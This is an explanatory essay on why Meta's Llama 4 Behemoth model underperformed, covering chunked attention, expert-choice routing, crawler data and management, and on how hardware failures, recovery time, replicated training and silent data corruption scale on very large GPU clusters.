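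If it is correct, Meta lost between two and four days out of 74 to failures, which cannot explain a delay from April to the autumn. The cluster was more reliable per GPU than the one used for Llama 3. The figures work out to about 83,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, compared with about 51,000 for the earlier run. Meta's engineers had reduced some previously common faults, partly by removing malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. This experience evidently carried over to a cluster twice the size.

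Effective training time does not capture every hardware fault, because a faulty chip can silently produce wrong numbers and damage a model without stopping the job. Some of the faults in Meta's run took days to track down. Engineers caught several of these, and the paper does not report lasting damage. The machines were therefore probably not the main problem, though errors that nobody noticed could have done some harm.

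### An outside reconstruction

The most detailed explanation of what went wrong comes from the SemiAnalysis article by Patel and colleagues. They propose four main causes: chunked attention, expert-choice routing, data quality, and the way Meta planned and coordinated its experiments. They introduce the list with "we believe", give no measurements from the run, and do not identify their sources. Meta has not confirmed any of it. Chunked attention and expert-choice routing can at least be checked for plausibility, because both have known weaknesses.

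### Chunked attention

In a language model's attention layers, each token can normally draw information from all the tokens before it, so a text of T tokens involves about T²/2 pairs, and doubling the length quadruples the work. Chunked attention divides the text into blocks and limits each token to earlier ones in the same block. Scout and Maverick use blocks of 8,192 tokens (Hugging Face, 2025). Meta pre-trained these models on texts of up to about 260,000 tokens, or 32 blocks. At that length, a chunked layer does about one thirty-second of the usual work.

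The drawback appears at the boundary between blocks. Token 8,192 can attend to the 8,191 tokens before it, but token 8,193 starts a new block, so in that layer it can't attend to any earlier tokens. If the boundary falls in the middle of an equation, the layer has to process the right-hand side without the left.

A common alternative is a sliding window, which moves forward one token at a time. With a window of the same length, token 8,193 would attend to tokens 2 to 8,192 and lose only token 1. This takes about twice as much attention computation, because a token in a sliding window nearly always attends to 8,191 earlier tokens, while a token in a block attends to about 4,096 on average.

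Stacking layers also extends the reach of sliding windows. By the second layer, each token in the window already carries information from further back, so information from the start of a long text can move forward in stages. Chunks with fixed boundaries block it at the same places in every layer. Llama 4 gets around this by making every fourth layer an ordinary one that attends to the full text. vLLM, a project that makes software for running language models, describes the same arrangement of one full layer to three chunked ones.

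Patel and colleagues argue that this was not enough for a model that had to reason. Such a model's written reasoning often runs longer than one block, and the model needs to refer back reliably to earlier steps. They also say Meta lacked the tests on long texts that would have exposed the weakness.

The problem would have been easy to miss without such tests. The first 100 tokens of each block make up only 1.2% of the text, so even a sharp rise in the loss on those tokens would hardly change the average. Experiments on texts shorter than 8,192 tokens would not have revealed it, because each text fits into one block, where chunked attention is identical to ordinary attention.

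However, Maverick has the same layout and can still use information that lies many blocks away. In a test reported by Hugging Face, it translated to and from a rare language with the help of a book in the prompt. With the full book instead of half of it, the score fell from 54.0 to 50.8 in one direction and rose from 46.4 to 46.7 in the other. But looking something up in a book is easier than following a long argument, and Meta has published neither Behemoth's block length nor a comparison with another kind of attention. Chunked attention may well have held back Behemoth's reasoning, but it is a less convincing reason for a weak model overall.

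### Expert-choice routing

The routing problem is more serious. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the router scores every expert for each token. The example below uses invented scores for 8 tokens and 4 experts.

| Token | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
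| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Most companies use token-choice routing, in which each token goes to the expert or experts with the highest scores in its row. If each token gets one expert, tokens 1, 2 and 5 all go to expert A, and only token 3 goes to B. Expert A then has 50% more work than its even share of two tokens, and the chips holding the other experts wait for it to finish. Expert B gets too little training. Developers usually correct the imbalance by adjusting the router during training.

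Expert-choice routing, which Google introduced in 2022, removes the imbalance by reading the table in columns. Each expert takes the N tokens that score highest for it. N = K × T/E, where K is the average number of experts per token, T is the number of tokens and E is the number of experts, so here N = 1 × 8/4 = 2. Expert A takes tokens 2 and 5, B takes 3 and 5, C takes 4 and 6, and D takes 7 and 8. Every expert has the same amount of work, which is attractive on a large cluster, but token 5 gets two experts and token 1 gets none.

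Expert A does not process token 1 because tokens 2 and 5, which come later in the text, have higher scores. At position 1, the model is supposed to learn to predict token 2, but the routing there already depends on token 2, which gives the model a small clue about the answer. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) explains that the model learns to rely on information about future tokens that it will not have when people use it.

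A model in use writes one token at a time. With T = 1, the formula assigns each expert N = 1/4 of a token. If all four experts take the token anyway, it is processed by four times as many experts as the average token in training. The operator could instead let the experts choose among tokens from many users' conversations, but they would have far fewer to choose from than in training. Patel and colleagues give the example of a training pass with 16 texts of 8,000 tokens, which offers 128,000 tokens. With 16 conversations in progress, there would be only 16. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) points out that this would also raise privacy concerns, because one user's answer would depend on other users' conversations.

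Engineers have also tried training a second, smaller router to predict which tokens the experts would have picked. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) describes this approach. The predictions can be noisy and unstable. Engineers have also tried finishing training with token choice, so that the model adapts to the method it will need later.

According to Patel and colleagues, Meta switched to token choice partway through the run. They say this is normal for such models, but that the resulting drop in performance left Behemoth meaningfully worse than if Meta had used token choice from the start. They do not say how large the drop was or when Meta switched.

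The example shows why a switch would hurt performance. Token 1 now goes to expert A, which has never selected tokens like it. Token 5 no longer goes to expert B, although the later layers were trained to use B's output. The model has to relearn part of what it had learned in the remaining computing time, and it loses any progress that came from leaked clues.

A leak of this kind is also hard to notice. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) warns that it lowers the loss in training and on held-out text, so the model seems better than it is. The damage appears only when the model generates text freely. Engineers who watched Behemoth's loss curve, or compared expert choice with token choice by loss, could therefore have preferred the flawed method.

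It is less clear how much the leak damaged Behemoth. In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, Dwarkesh Patel repeats a rumour that the leak explains Llama 4's poor results, but says he doesn't fully understand why such a small departure from normal conditions would matter so much. The rumour may come from the SemiAnalysis article, so it adds little support. Meta's description of Maverick, in which each token goes to a shared expert and one of 128 others, fits token choice. This is consistent with Meta having switched from expert choice or never having used it.

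### The new web crawler

Before Behemoth, Meta had relied on public collections of web pages such as Common Crawl. Patel and colleagues report that Meta switched partway through the run to pages gathered by its own crawler, a program that downloads websites automatically. They consider an in-house crawler generally better, but say the team struggled to clean the new pages and remove duplicates because it had never tested its procedures at that scale.

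A model that sees duplicates of a page many times tends to memorise it, and the computing time spent on the repeats is largely wasted. Changing the data source mid-run also makes the loss harder to interpret. The loss depends on how predictable the text is as well as on how good the model is, so a jump after the change could come from dirty data, a harder mix of pages or a fault elsewhere. If Meta changed its routing in the same run, its engineers had to separate the effects of the two changes.

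Meta did need more data. Behemoth used more than twice as many tokens as Llama 3, and Meta, unlike its main rivals, did not train on YouTube videos, according to the same article. But the article's estimate of how much data Behemoth needed is unreliable. It gives the figure as "3-4x order of magnitude" more tokens than Llama 3's 15 trillion, which literally means thousands of times more. Even if it means three to four times, or 45 to 60 trillion, that is well above what Meta's figure of "more than 30 trillion" suggests.

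The other Llama 4 models also complicate the bad-data explanation. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of public information, lists about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. Nobody has said how much of this data the three models shared. If they shared most of it, bad data should have hurt all three, so it would not explain why Meta released Scout and Maverick but held back Behemoth.

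### Untested changes and divided leadership

Patel and colleagues also describe competing research directions at Meta, with no leader to decide between them. As a result, Meta built some design choices into the model without proper ablations, which are experiments that train two versions of a small model with a single difference between them. Meta also poorly managed its scaling ladders, which repeat such tests at increasing model sizes.

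Llama 4 had seven major changes to test. It was Meta's first family of mixture-of-experts models, and it had a new attention layout, some layers that did not encode token position, and a design that handled text and images together from the beginning. Meta had also developed a new method, MetaP, for setting learning rates and other training controls. The other two changes were the routing method and the crawler. If, for illustration, each change had an independent 10% chance of containing a serious undiscovered flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw would be 52%. Modest risks can therefore add up quickly when a team does too little testing.

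Meta said it found that the training settings it chose with MetaP carried over well to models of different width and depth, and to different amounts of training data. This is evidence about those settings, but not about whether a particular router or type of attention was a good choice.

### Other accounts from Meta

People at Meta gave CNBC a somewhat different history, which Siegler quotes in *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*. They traced Llama 4's problems to January 2025, when the success of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 surprised Meta. R1 used a mixture of experts. Some of Meta's staff wanted to keep the dense design of earlier Llama models, which used every parameter for every token, but executives saw a chance to build something cheaper and overtake OpenAI.

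The dates make this hard to accept as it stands. Meta's announcement on 5 April came about ten weeks after R1 appeared. Pre-training Behemoth on 30 trillion tokens would have taken about seven of those weeks, leaving three for designing and testing the model and for the later training that Meta had already described. Meta had probably been working on a mixture of experts before January, and R1 may have settled an existing argument. Even so, the CNBC account supports the view that Meta was divided and committed to an unfamiliar design in a hurry.

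Windows Central's *Former chief AI scientist calls Meta's Alexandr Wang young and inexperienced* reports that LeCun also blamed haste, saying Zuckerberg had pressed the developers to move too fast. LeCun spoke on the record, but he was leaving to found a company and was openly critical of the new leadership, so he was not a neutral observer.

None of these people mentioned failing hardware. Meta did describe size as a difficulty, but in the training after pre-training, which it called "a significant challenge" for a model with 2 trillion parameters. Developers often begin this stage by showing the model examples of good answers. Meta had discarded about half of its examples as too easy for the smaller models, and it had to discard 95% for Behemoth. It also rebuilt its software for reinforcement learning. The old system kept every model used in the process in the memory of all the GPUs, which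 was impractical at this size. The new one placed different models on separate groups of GPUs, which Meta said made training about ten times as efficient.

### Size, novelty and management

The four causes in the SemiAnalysis account have less to do with size than one might expect of a model called Behemoth.

| Suggested cause | Size | Novelty | Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunked attention | Hardly: a small model has the same blind spot | Main factor: new to Llama | Too few tests on long texts |
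| Expert-choice routing | Minor: even workloads matter more on a big cluster | Main factor: first mixture of experts | Switch in mid-run |
| New web crawler | Substantial: twice as much data, and cleaning untested at that scale | Substantial: new source | Change in mid-run |
| Untested choices and divided leadership | Minor: mistakes cost more | More changes to test | Main factor |

This classification depends on the account being accurate, and some causes fit more than one category. Meta probably chose both technical shortcuts because it wanted a very large model that could handle very long texts, so its ambition about size contributed to the flaws, even though they would also have been present in a small model. Meta could have found them with a cheap experiment, by training a small model with expert choice, letting it write freely, and comparing the result with a token-choice model. But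 its engineers would have needed to know that the ordinary loss can mislead, and their experience with dense models would not have taught them that.

This suggests that the transfer share can take two quite different values within one company. Meta's knowledge of how to keep a cluster running seems to have still applied when the number of chips doubled. Its knowledge of how to design dense models was much less useful for a mixture of experts, even though the new run needed only about 1.4 times as much computing. A lab that was new to large clusters but had already trained several mixture-of-experts models might have had the opposite problem.

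Meta's response also risked losing some of the new lessons. LeCun said in the interview reported by The Decoder that Zuckerberg "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization". Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* reports that by mid-August 2025 Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers from other companies, including over 20 from OpenAI. These hires brought experience of other large runs but had not been at Meta when Behemoth went wrong.

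## How failures and recovery time grow with the number of chips

Meta probably lost only two to four days of Behemoth's pre-training to failures on 32,000 GPUs, but its engineers calculated that a cluster three times as large, run the same way, would lose more than half its time. Some of that loss follows from arithmetic, however skilled the engineers are. The rest depends on how quickly a company can restart a stopped job and how often it expects the hardware to fail.

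### Why size alone hurts synchronous training

Suppose that each server fails r times a day on average, and that one failure does not make another more likely. A job on N servers then has N × r failures a day, so the average time between failures, in days, is

M = 1/(N × r)

Doubling the number of servers halves M, the mean time between failures, even though each server is as reliable as before. In synchronous training, each failure stops all the chips.

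Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, tested this rule on 11 months of records from two Meta clusters, covering 4 million jobs. Jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for 7.9 hours. With 128 times as many GPUs, the average time between failures was about 145 times shorter. The rule held from about 32 GPUs to about 4,000, the size of the largest jobs.

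If each recovery takes a time R, the effective training time is roughly

(M − R)/M = 1 − N × r × R

If the recovery time R stays fixed, the share of time lost to failures grows in proportion to the number of chips N. But R usually grows too, because more chips have to connect to each other and start together. If R also grew in proportion to N, tripling the number of chips would multiply the lost share by nine.

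This formula assumes evenly spaced failures. Real failures come at random, so some arrive while the job is still recovering from the last one, and the two recoveries overlap. With fully random failures the effective share is e^(−R/M), which is almost the same as the formula's result when R is much shorter than M and noticeably higher otherwise. Both versions leave out the work a job repeats after going back to a checkpoint. Kokolis and colleagues allow for this by adding half the interval between checkpoints to R.

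### Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs

At the rate Salpekar and colleagues give for Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, the job stopped about once every 157 minutes. It lost 3–5% of its time, which works out to between five and eight minutes per interruption. Their list of causes is unusually complete:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 163 | 24% |
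| PCIe devices (parts plugged into the server's internal connections) | 122 | 18% |
| Operating-system faults and reboots | 77 | 11% |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9% |
| Faulty GPU processors | 50 | 7% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7% |
| Maintenance | 42 | 6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4% |
| Other or unknown | 12 | 2% |

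Faulty GPU processors had once been the most common cause of failures. PCIe problems had been negligible, but rose partly because of a firmware bug in the drives. Meta's knowledge of particular faults therefore went out of date as its engineers fixed them and others became common. The automation stayed useful for longer; for example, it could find and remove servers with the newly common PCIe faults, although numerical errors often needed manual investigation.

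### Where ten minutes go

Salpekar and colleagues calculated an effective training time of 44% for about 100,000 GPUs, assuming a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery.

During recovery, a job that gives back all its GPUs and requests a new set can wait up to five minutes for them, though keeping spare servers ready avoids most of this wait. Loading the software and the checkpoint takes about as long on a large cluster as on a small one. The first training step then takes several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile programs and prepare the first data.

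The remaining part, setting up connections between the GPUs, grew from 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs to about 200 seconds at 98,000, which is about twelve times as long for six times as many GPUs. Before training can begin, the process running each GPU has to learn which other processes are in the job and how to reach them. Nvidia's standard communication library, NCCL, does this in tens of seconds with fewer than 1,000 GPUs.

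*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), a paper on Meta's modified version of NCCL, explains why setting up communication between GPUs takes so much longer on a big cluster. All the processes contact one central server, which handles them one at a time, so at 100,000 GPUs the last one waits 100 seconds to connect. The software also maps the network, and the work grows with the square of the number of GPUs. Mapping took 10 seconds at 48,000 GPUs and would take around 100 at 100,000. Above 64,000 processes, the queue for connections overflows, and some connections drop without an error message.

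In all, the standard library took more than four minutes at 96,000 GPUs. Meta's engineers replaced the central queue, rewrote the calculations so that the work grew only in proportion to the number of GPUs, and cut the rounds of information exchange from seven to four. They made one main part of the process up to 11 times faster. It is not obvious how this fits with the 200 seconds that Salpekar and colleagues measured with an already customised library. They may have used an earlier version or counted more of the set-up, since a job creates about ten separate groups of communicating GPUs.

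ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had dealt with a similar problem at a smaller scale. *MegaScale* (2024) reports that connection set-up originally took 1,047 seconds on 2,048 GPUs. ByteDance's engineers cut this to under 5 seconds, and to under 30 on more than 10,000 GPUs, partly by removing points where every process had to wait for all the others. An engineer familiar with this work would have known where to look for trouble at 100,000 GPUs, but would still have had to find new solutions.

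### Eighteen minutes or fifty

The 18-minute figure implies nearly three times as many interruptions as the failure rate at 32,000 GPUs does. With eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs need 12,500 servers. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, they would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. One every 18 minutes would be 80 a day.

The table below adds the changes one at a time, taking six minutes as the recovery time at 32,000 GPUs.

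| Case | Minutes between failures | Minutes to recover | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 GPUs | 157 | 6 | 96% |
| 100,000 GPUs, nothing else changed | 50 | 6 | 88% |
| Slower recovery as well | 50 | 10 | 80% |
| More failures per server as well | 18 | 10 | 44% |

Having more chips and restarting them more slowly takes the job from 96% to 80%. The remaining drop of 36 percentage points, to 44%, comes from assuming that each server fails almost three times as often.

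It is unclear whether anyone measured this higher rate. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the 18 minutes to "estimates from our studies" in their introduction and to "production data" later on, and they assume it in their final calculation. They mention experience of training at around this size, so they may have measured it. But they could run their own full-scale experiments only once, and briefly, so the figure is more likely to be a projection from other clusters.

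One candidate is the larger of the two research clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, which used Nvidia's older A100 chips. It had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, a cluster the size of Meta's full-scale test would average almost exactly 18 minutes between failures. This may be a coincidence. The smaller cluster followed the same design but had only 2.34 failures per 1,000 servers a day, which would give 50 minutes.

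The higher rate could also be realistic. OpenAI's engineers found that new equipment fails most in its first weeks. Meta's network linked GPUs in several buildings, so it probably needed more long cables and switches per GPU. Some faults, such as the overflowing connection queue, appear only above a certain size. The simple rule leaves them out because it assumes that each server's failure rate doesn't depend on how many others are in the job.

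Even on one cluster, the failure rate varies widely over time. On the larger research cluster, it ranged from about 2.5 to about 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day within a year. A driver bug and then a batch of faulty network links each raised the rate temporarily. Some increases appeared only because engineers had added a health check that detected faults they had previously missed.

The 44% is uncertain for other reasons too. If failures are random, a 10-minute recovery and an 18-minute average interval give 57% instead. But the calculation also leaves out repeated work, which could be considerable. Meta's new system normally saves a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. If random failures came every 18 minutes on average, only about one in six stretches between failures would last that long. A synchronous job would therefore have to save far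 more often.

At larger sizes, the assumed failure rate matters less because any plausible rate would cause problems. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume four interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a rate they take from Llama 3. They project a failure every 30 minutes at 96,000 GPUs and every five minutes at 600,000. They think a full restart on the larger cluster could take more than an hour, in which case the job would make almost no progress. They propose that each group of GPUs carry backup portions of other groups' work, but have tested this only in simulation.

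### Replicas that fail separately

Meta's solution was to stop restarting the whole cluster after each failure. In the full-scale test of the new system, Salpekar and colleagues divided about 98,000 GPUs in four buildings into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. Every replica holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of each batch. At the end of each step, GPUs in matching positions sum their gradients across the replicas. All the replicas then make the same update, so their copies of the model stay identical.

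When a GPU fails, its replica drops out of the exchange. The other replicas wait 60 seconds before treating it as lost. By then, some GPUs may have received the combined gradients and others may not, so a lead GPU in each surviving replica checks whether the rest finished the exchange. If they all did, the replica applies the update. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats the step without the failed replica. Training continues with the remaining 11 replicas, and each step uses about a twelfth less data.

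Meanwhile the failed replica gets a new server and restarts. Only 8,192 GPUs have to reconnect, and the other 90,000 do not have to wait.

Getting the replica back into the job is harder, because the others keep training while it copies the model from them. By the time it has finished, its copy would normally be out of date. Meta's engineers solved this by letting it take part in one step without doing any training. Suppose the healthy replicas are about to start step 100. The returning replica copies the model as it stood after step 99, while they calculate their gradients for step 100. It then joins the exchange with a gradient of zero:

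g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₁ + 0

Adding zero does not change the sum, so the returning replica applies exactly the same update to the same model as the others. All 12 replicas can then start step 101 together. The copy also has to include the optimizer's records, because these affect the update. Each returning GPU fetches its part directly from a healthy replica instead of central storage, so that the copy finishes within one 20-second step.

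Much of this needed new software. NCCL usually fixes the list of participating GPUs at the start of a job, so Meta wrote its own program for exchanging gradients between replicas. CPUs keep track of which replicas are present, while the GPUs move the data. In tests, the program was about as fast as NCCL.

With more replicas, each failure removes less computing power, but each replica has fewer GPUs to hold a full copy of the model. Meta settled on between 10 and 20 replicas.

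### Three minutes and 80%

Salpekar and colleagues report that the new design cuts the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raises effective training time from 44% to 80%. Repairing a replica still takes 10 minutes, but for 7 of them the other 11 replicas keep working:

(8 + 7 × 11/12)/18 = 80%

(Their printed formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12. This is presumably a misprint, since it would give 68%.)

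When the engineers shut down a replica, training stopped for about three minutes, and when the replica returned, the first full step took about 100 seconds longer than normal. The total stall was therefore closer to five minutes, which gives an effective share of about 72%. The engineers traced 90 seconds of the first delay to a bug and a feature that smooths changes in power use. They had found solutions for both, which would bring the total down to about three minutes, but had not yet repeated the test on a cluster of that size.

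The benefit also depends on the disputed failure rate. With a failure every 50 minutes, cutting each stall to the same three minutes would raise effective training time from 80% to 93%. That gain is still worthwhile on a cluster this expensive, but the old method looks workable at that failure rate.

Meta tested the system's speed at full scale, but tested its effect on the model only at a smaller scale. On 98,000 GPUs, each GPU worked as fast as without the new system, both with all 12 replicas and with 11. To see whether losing and regaining replicas harmed the model, the engineers used 256 GPUs to train much smaller mixture-of-experts models, with 3 billion active parameters, on 500 billion tokens. They removed up to three replicas at once, in some cases for 4,000 steps. The loss temporarily fluctuated more, then returned to its usual course. Lowering the learning rate while replicas were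 missing reduced the fluctuations.

This is reasonable evidence that the method is safe, although a large model could react differently. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that almost no company can afford to repeat full-scale runs just to compare them.

### ByteDance's shorter stops

ByteDance still stopped the whole job but focused on shortening each stop. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that achieved up to 97% effective training time in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs.

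ByteRobust quickly removes a group of suspect servers instead of searching for the exact fault while thousands of GPUs stand idle. When a job hangs, it compares what every process is doing. Most healthy processes are stuck at the same point, so it looks for the exceptions and finds a group of servers that they share. It may remove eight servers when only one or two are faulty, and engineers can examine the removed servers later.

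Spare servers with the software already loaded replace the removed servers. ByteDance keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, based on past failure rates. For a job on 1,024 servers, it needs only four, because several servers rarely fail at once. The system also saves a checkpoint at every step and keeps a backup in another server's memory, which slows training by less than 1%. The backup is on a server outside any group that the system might remove along with the original, so removing a whole group does not destroy both copies.

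Wan and colleagues compared two ways to restart training to apply a code change: a complete restart and a quicker one that leaves the servers in place. With eight times as many GPUs (16,384 instead of 2,048), the complete restart took about 1.7 times as long (768 seconds instead of 454), and the quicker one about 1.4 times as long (65 seconds instead of 46).

If ByteDance could keep recovery to two minutes at 100,000 GPUs, a synchronous job would spend 89% of its time training even with a failure every 18 minutes, a higher share than with Meta's redesign. But ByteDance has not reported results for a job that large. Meta needed 200 seconds for connection set-up alone, which would limit a synchronous job to about 81% even if the rest of recovery were instant.

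Its records also cover two models trained on the same 9,600 GPUs. A dense model had 175 incidents in three months, and a mixture-of-experts model had 125 in one month, more than twice the daily rate. These counts include planned restarts to change the code, which were more frequent for the mixture-of-experts model. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the custom code that mixture-of-experts models need, whereas dense models use code that many developers have optimised for years. A job's failure rate therefore depends on how unfamiliar its software is as well as on how many chips it uses.

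### Chips that give wrong answers

A faulty chip can produce wrong numbers without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. It can result from wear or from manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. Because training adds the gradients from all the GPUs together, one bad value can spread to every copy of the model within a step.

The 37 interruptions that Meta attributed to numerical errors came from only seven servers, so at least 30 came from servers that had already caused an interruption. Finding the servers took between several hours and several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers looked up which server had held those parameters and ran diagnostic tests to identify the fault.

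OpenAI's torch.sum bug was a software error that looked as if it might be a hardware fault. Silent corruption is a hardware fault that can look like a software bug. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten ByteDance runs that started from the same checkpoint. Six had loss spikes, at different steps, and the other four seemed fine. A software bug would normally cause a spike at the same step each time, so the pattern pointed to a faulty chip. In other cases, ByteDance's engineers spent days or weeks looking for software bugs that did not exist.

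They also found that testing new hardware before use is not enough. Only a quarter of the confirmed cases showed up in these tests, and 40% appeared after about a year. A faulty chip may go wrong only with particular inputs, so standard tests can miss it. Estimates of the share of faulty chips missed differ even within ByteDance. Zheng and colleagues put it at over 60%, based on 23 faulty GPUs, whereas Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic tool misses 30%.

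A more reliable test is to repeat the actual training calculation. Zheng and colleagues split the cluster into two halves, give both the same data, and compare the results, which should match bit for bit. A mismatch narrows the search to a small group of GPUs, and the job can continue without them while a second comparison identifies the bad one. The method has cut diagnosis time from days to under an hour. It works only if the training software always produces exactly the same numbers from the same inputs, which engineers have to set up in advance.

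*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks for errors while the job is running. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. If C = A × B, then adding up each row of C must give the same result as multiplying A by the row totals of B, which takes much less computation than the full multiplication. Small differences can come from rounding as well as from errors, so the software repeats suspicious calculations when a GPU would otherwise be idle.

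In 35 million GPU-hours, this system found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Most of the incidents had not set off the training software's own alarms. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, similar to Meta's one interruption per 1.5 million, although the two companies counted different things. At ByteDance's rate, 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, and 100,000 would have more than one a day, which is too often for a company to spend several days investigating each one.

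In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated faults that make Nvidia's H100 chip produce wrong numbers, across 7,664 small training runs. Training usually tolerated rare errors, but faults in some parts of the chip severely disrupted it even at moderate error rates, especially with certain number formats. An error in a parameter's gradient becomes part of the model, unlike an error in a temporary value, which disappears once the value has been used.

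### What carried over to 100,000 GPUs

Diagnosis is the clearest example of know-how that still worked at a much larger scale. In a synchronous job, one stuck GPU soon leaves all the others waiting, so they all look faulty. Kokolis and colleagues, whose largest jobs used around 4,000 GPUs, recommended recording which GPUs had begun each exchange of data, to find the first exchange that some of them never joined. Meta's later tool uses a very similar method, tracing which GPUs are waiting for which others until it finds the ones holding up the job. This takes less than five seconds, even with 32,000 GPUs or more. The tool identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberate failures, though those tests used only hundreds of GPUs.

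Skill at diagnosing failures becomes more valuable as clusters grow. *SCOUT* (2026) points out that once a job saves frequent checkpoints in memory, diagnosis becomes the slowest part of recovery.

The practice of removing unreliable servers also carried over. On Meta's research clusters, engineers identified 40 servers that failed repeatedly without triggering the usual checks. Removing them reduced the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. ByteDance went further and was willing to remove whole groups of servers on suspicion.

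Meta also found a partial substitute for experience at the larger scale. Before the full cluster was available, Salpekar and colleagues simulated a 100,000-GPU job on ordinary processors, leaving out the calculations. They found that the replicas would need nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy, and reduced this to 0.7 seconds. When the real GPUs arrived, the delay was the same as in the simulation. Such a simulation can expose problems in the software that coordinates the GPUs, but not faults in the GPUs themselves.

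Full restarts did not carry over well. Meta's engineers had become good enough at them to lose only 3–5% of their time on 32,000 GPUs, and they kept improving each part of the process for the larger cluster. But recovery time needed to fall to make up for more frequent failures, and they concluded that they probably could not keep it from rising. Even if failures came only every 50 minutes, a 10-minute restart would have idled the equivalent of 20,000 GPUs.

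## What happens when the chips themselves are new

Meta's engineers based their estimates for 100,000 GPUs on chips whose common faults they already knew. When the company moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, the failure rate per chip was at first hundreds of times higher.

The move took place at Prometheus, a cluster in New Albany, Ohio. Lee and colleagues describe hundreds of thousands of GPUs spread across ordinary data centres, purpose-built AI buildings and quickly erected structures. Meta eventually wants about a million. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) reports that Meta used the first phase to train the Muse Wonder models, which it released on 12 October 2026.

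Meta had plenty of practice with big clusters by then. Its jobs ran on at most 512 GPUs in 2022 and on 16,000 in 2023, and its clusters then grew to more than 100,000, according to slides on its hardware by Arnold and Bowman (2025). Converge Digest reports that Meta emptied five neighbouring data centres to make room for 129,000 H100s. Still, Meta's Dan Rabinovitsj said in Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*, "We thought we had learned everything there is to learn about scale," but admitted that AI was proving otherwise every day.

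### A rack that works as one machine

In an H100 server, eight GPUs exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection, and anything that leaves the server travels over a slower network. The Blackwell racks at Prometheus extend NVLink to 72 GPUs. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes the version with Nvidia's GB300 chips. Eighteen trays hold four GPUs each, and nine more hold a total of 18 switch chips. Every GPU has one link to every switch chip, so each rack has 1,296 links. Any GPU can then send data to any other at up to 1.8 terabytes a second, so engineers can divide a large model among 72 GPUs instead of eight without using the slower network.

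The drawback is that 72 GPUs can now fail together. At Prometheus, one broken GPU could at first interrupt training across its whole rack. Many details about Prometheus come from Meta's post by way of the trade press, particularly ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian article that draws on The Register. Getting NVLink to work reliably across 72 GPUs was among Meta's hardest problems, because the links were longer than in the old servers and there were more than 600,000 of them. A slight loss of signal quality made links drop and reconnect repeatedly. If each link failed once every ten years on average, 600,000 links would produce about 164 failures a day.

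Other developers have had trouble with NVLink. Reflection AI found that most of its NVLink faults came from the switch chips rather than the GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* analyses a 504-GPU run in which NVLink errors made up 5 of 17 recorded failures, or 29%, compared with 1.7% in a larger reference cluster. The sample is small, and the comparison exaggerates the difference because the 17 failures include only faults that the GPU's driver reports with an error code.

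Cooling adds more parts that can break. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 GB200 chips, the first Blackwell type that Meta installed. The site is part of a planned one-gigawatt cluster, probably Prometheus. Each chip can draw up to 1,200 watts, too much for air cooling alone, but the buildings had no chilled water. Meta therefore placed two extra racks beside each rack of chips that move heat from the coolant into the air. In Meta's version of the design, a group of 72 GPUs takes up two racks, or six with the cooling equipment.

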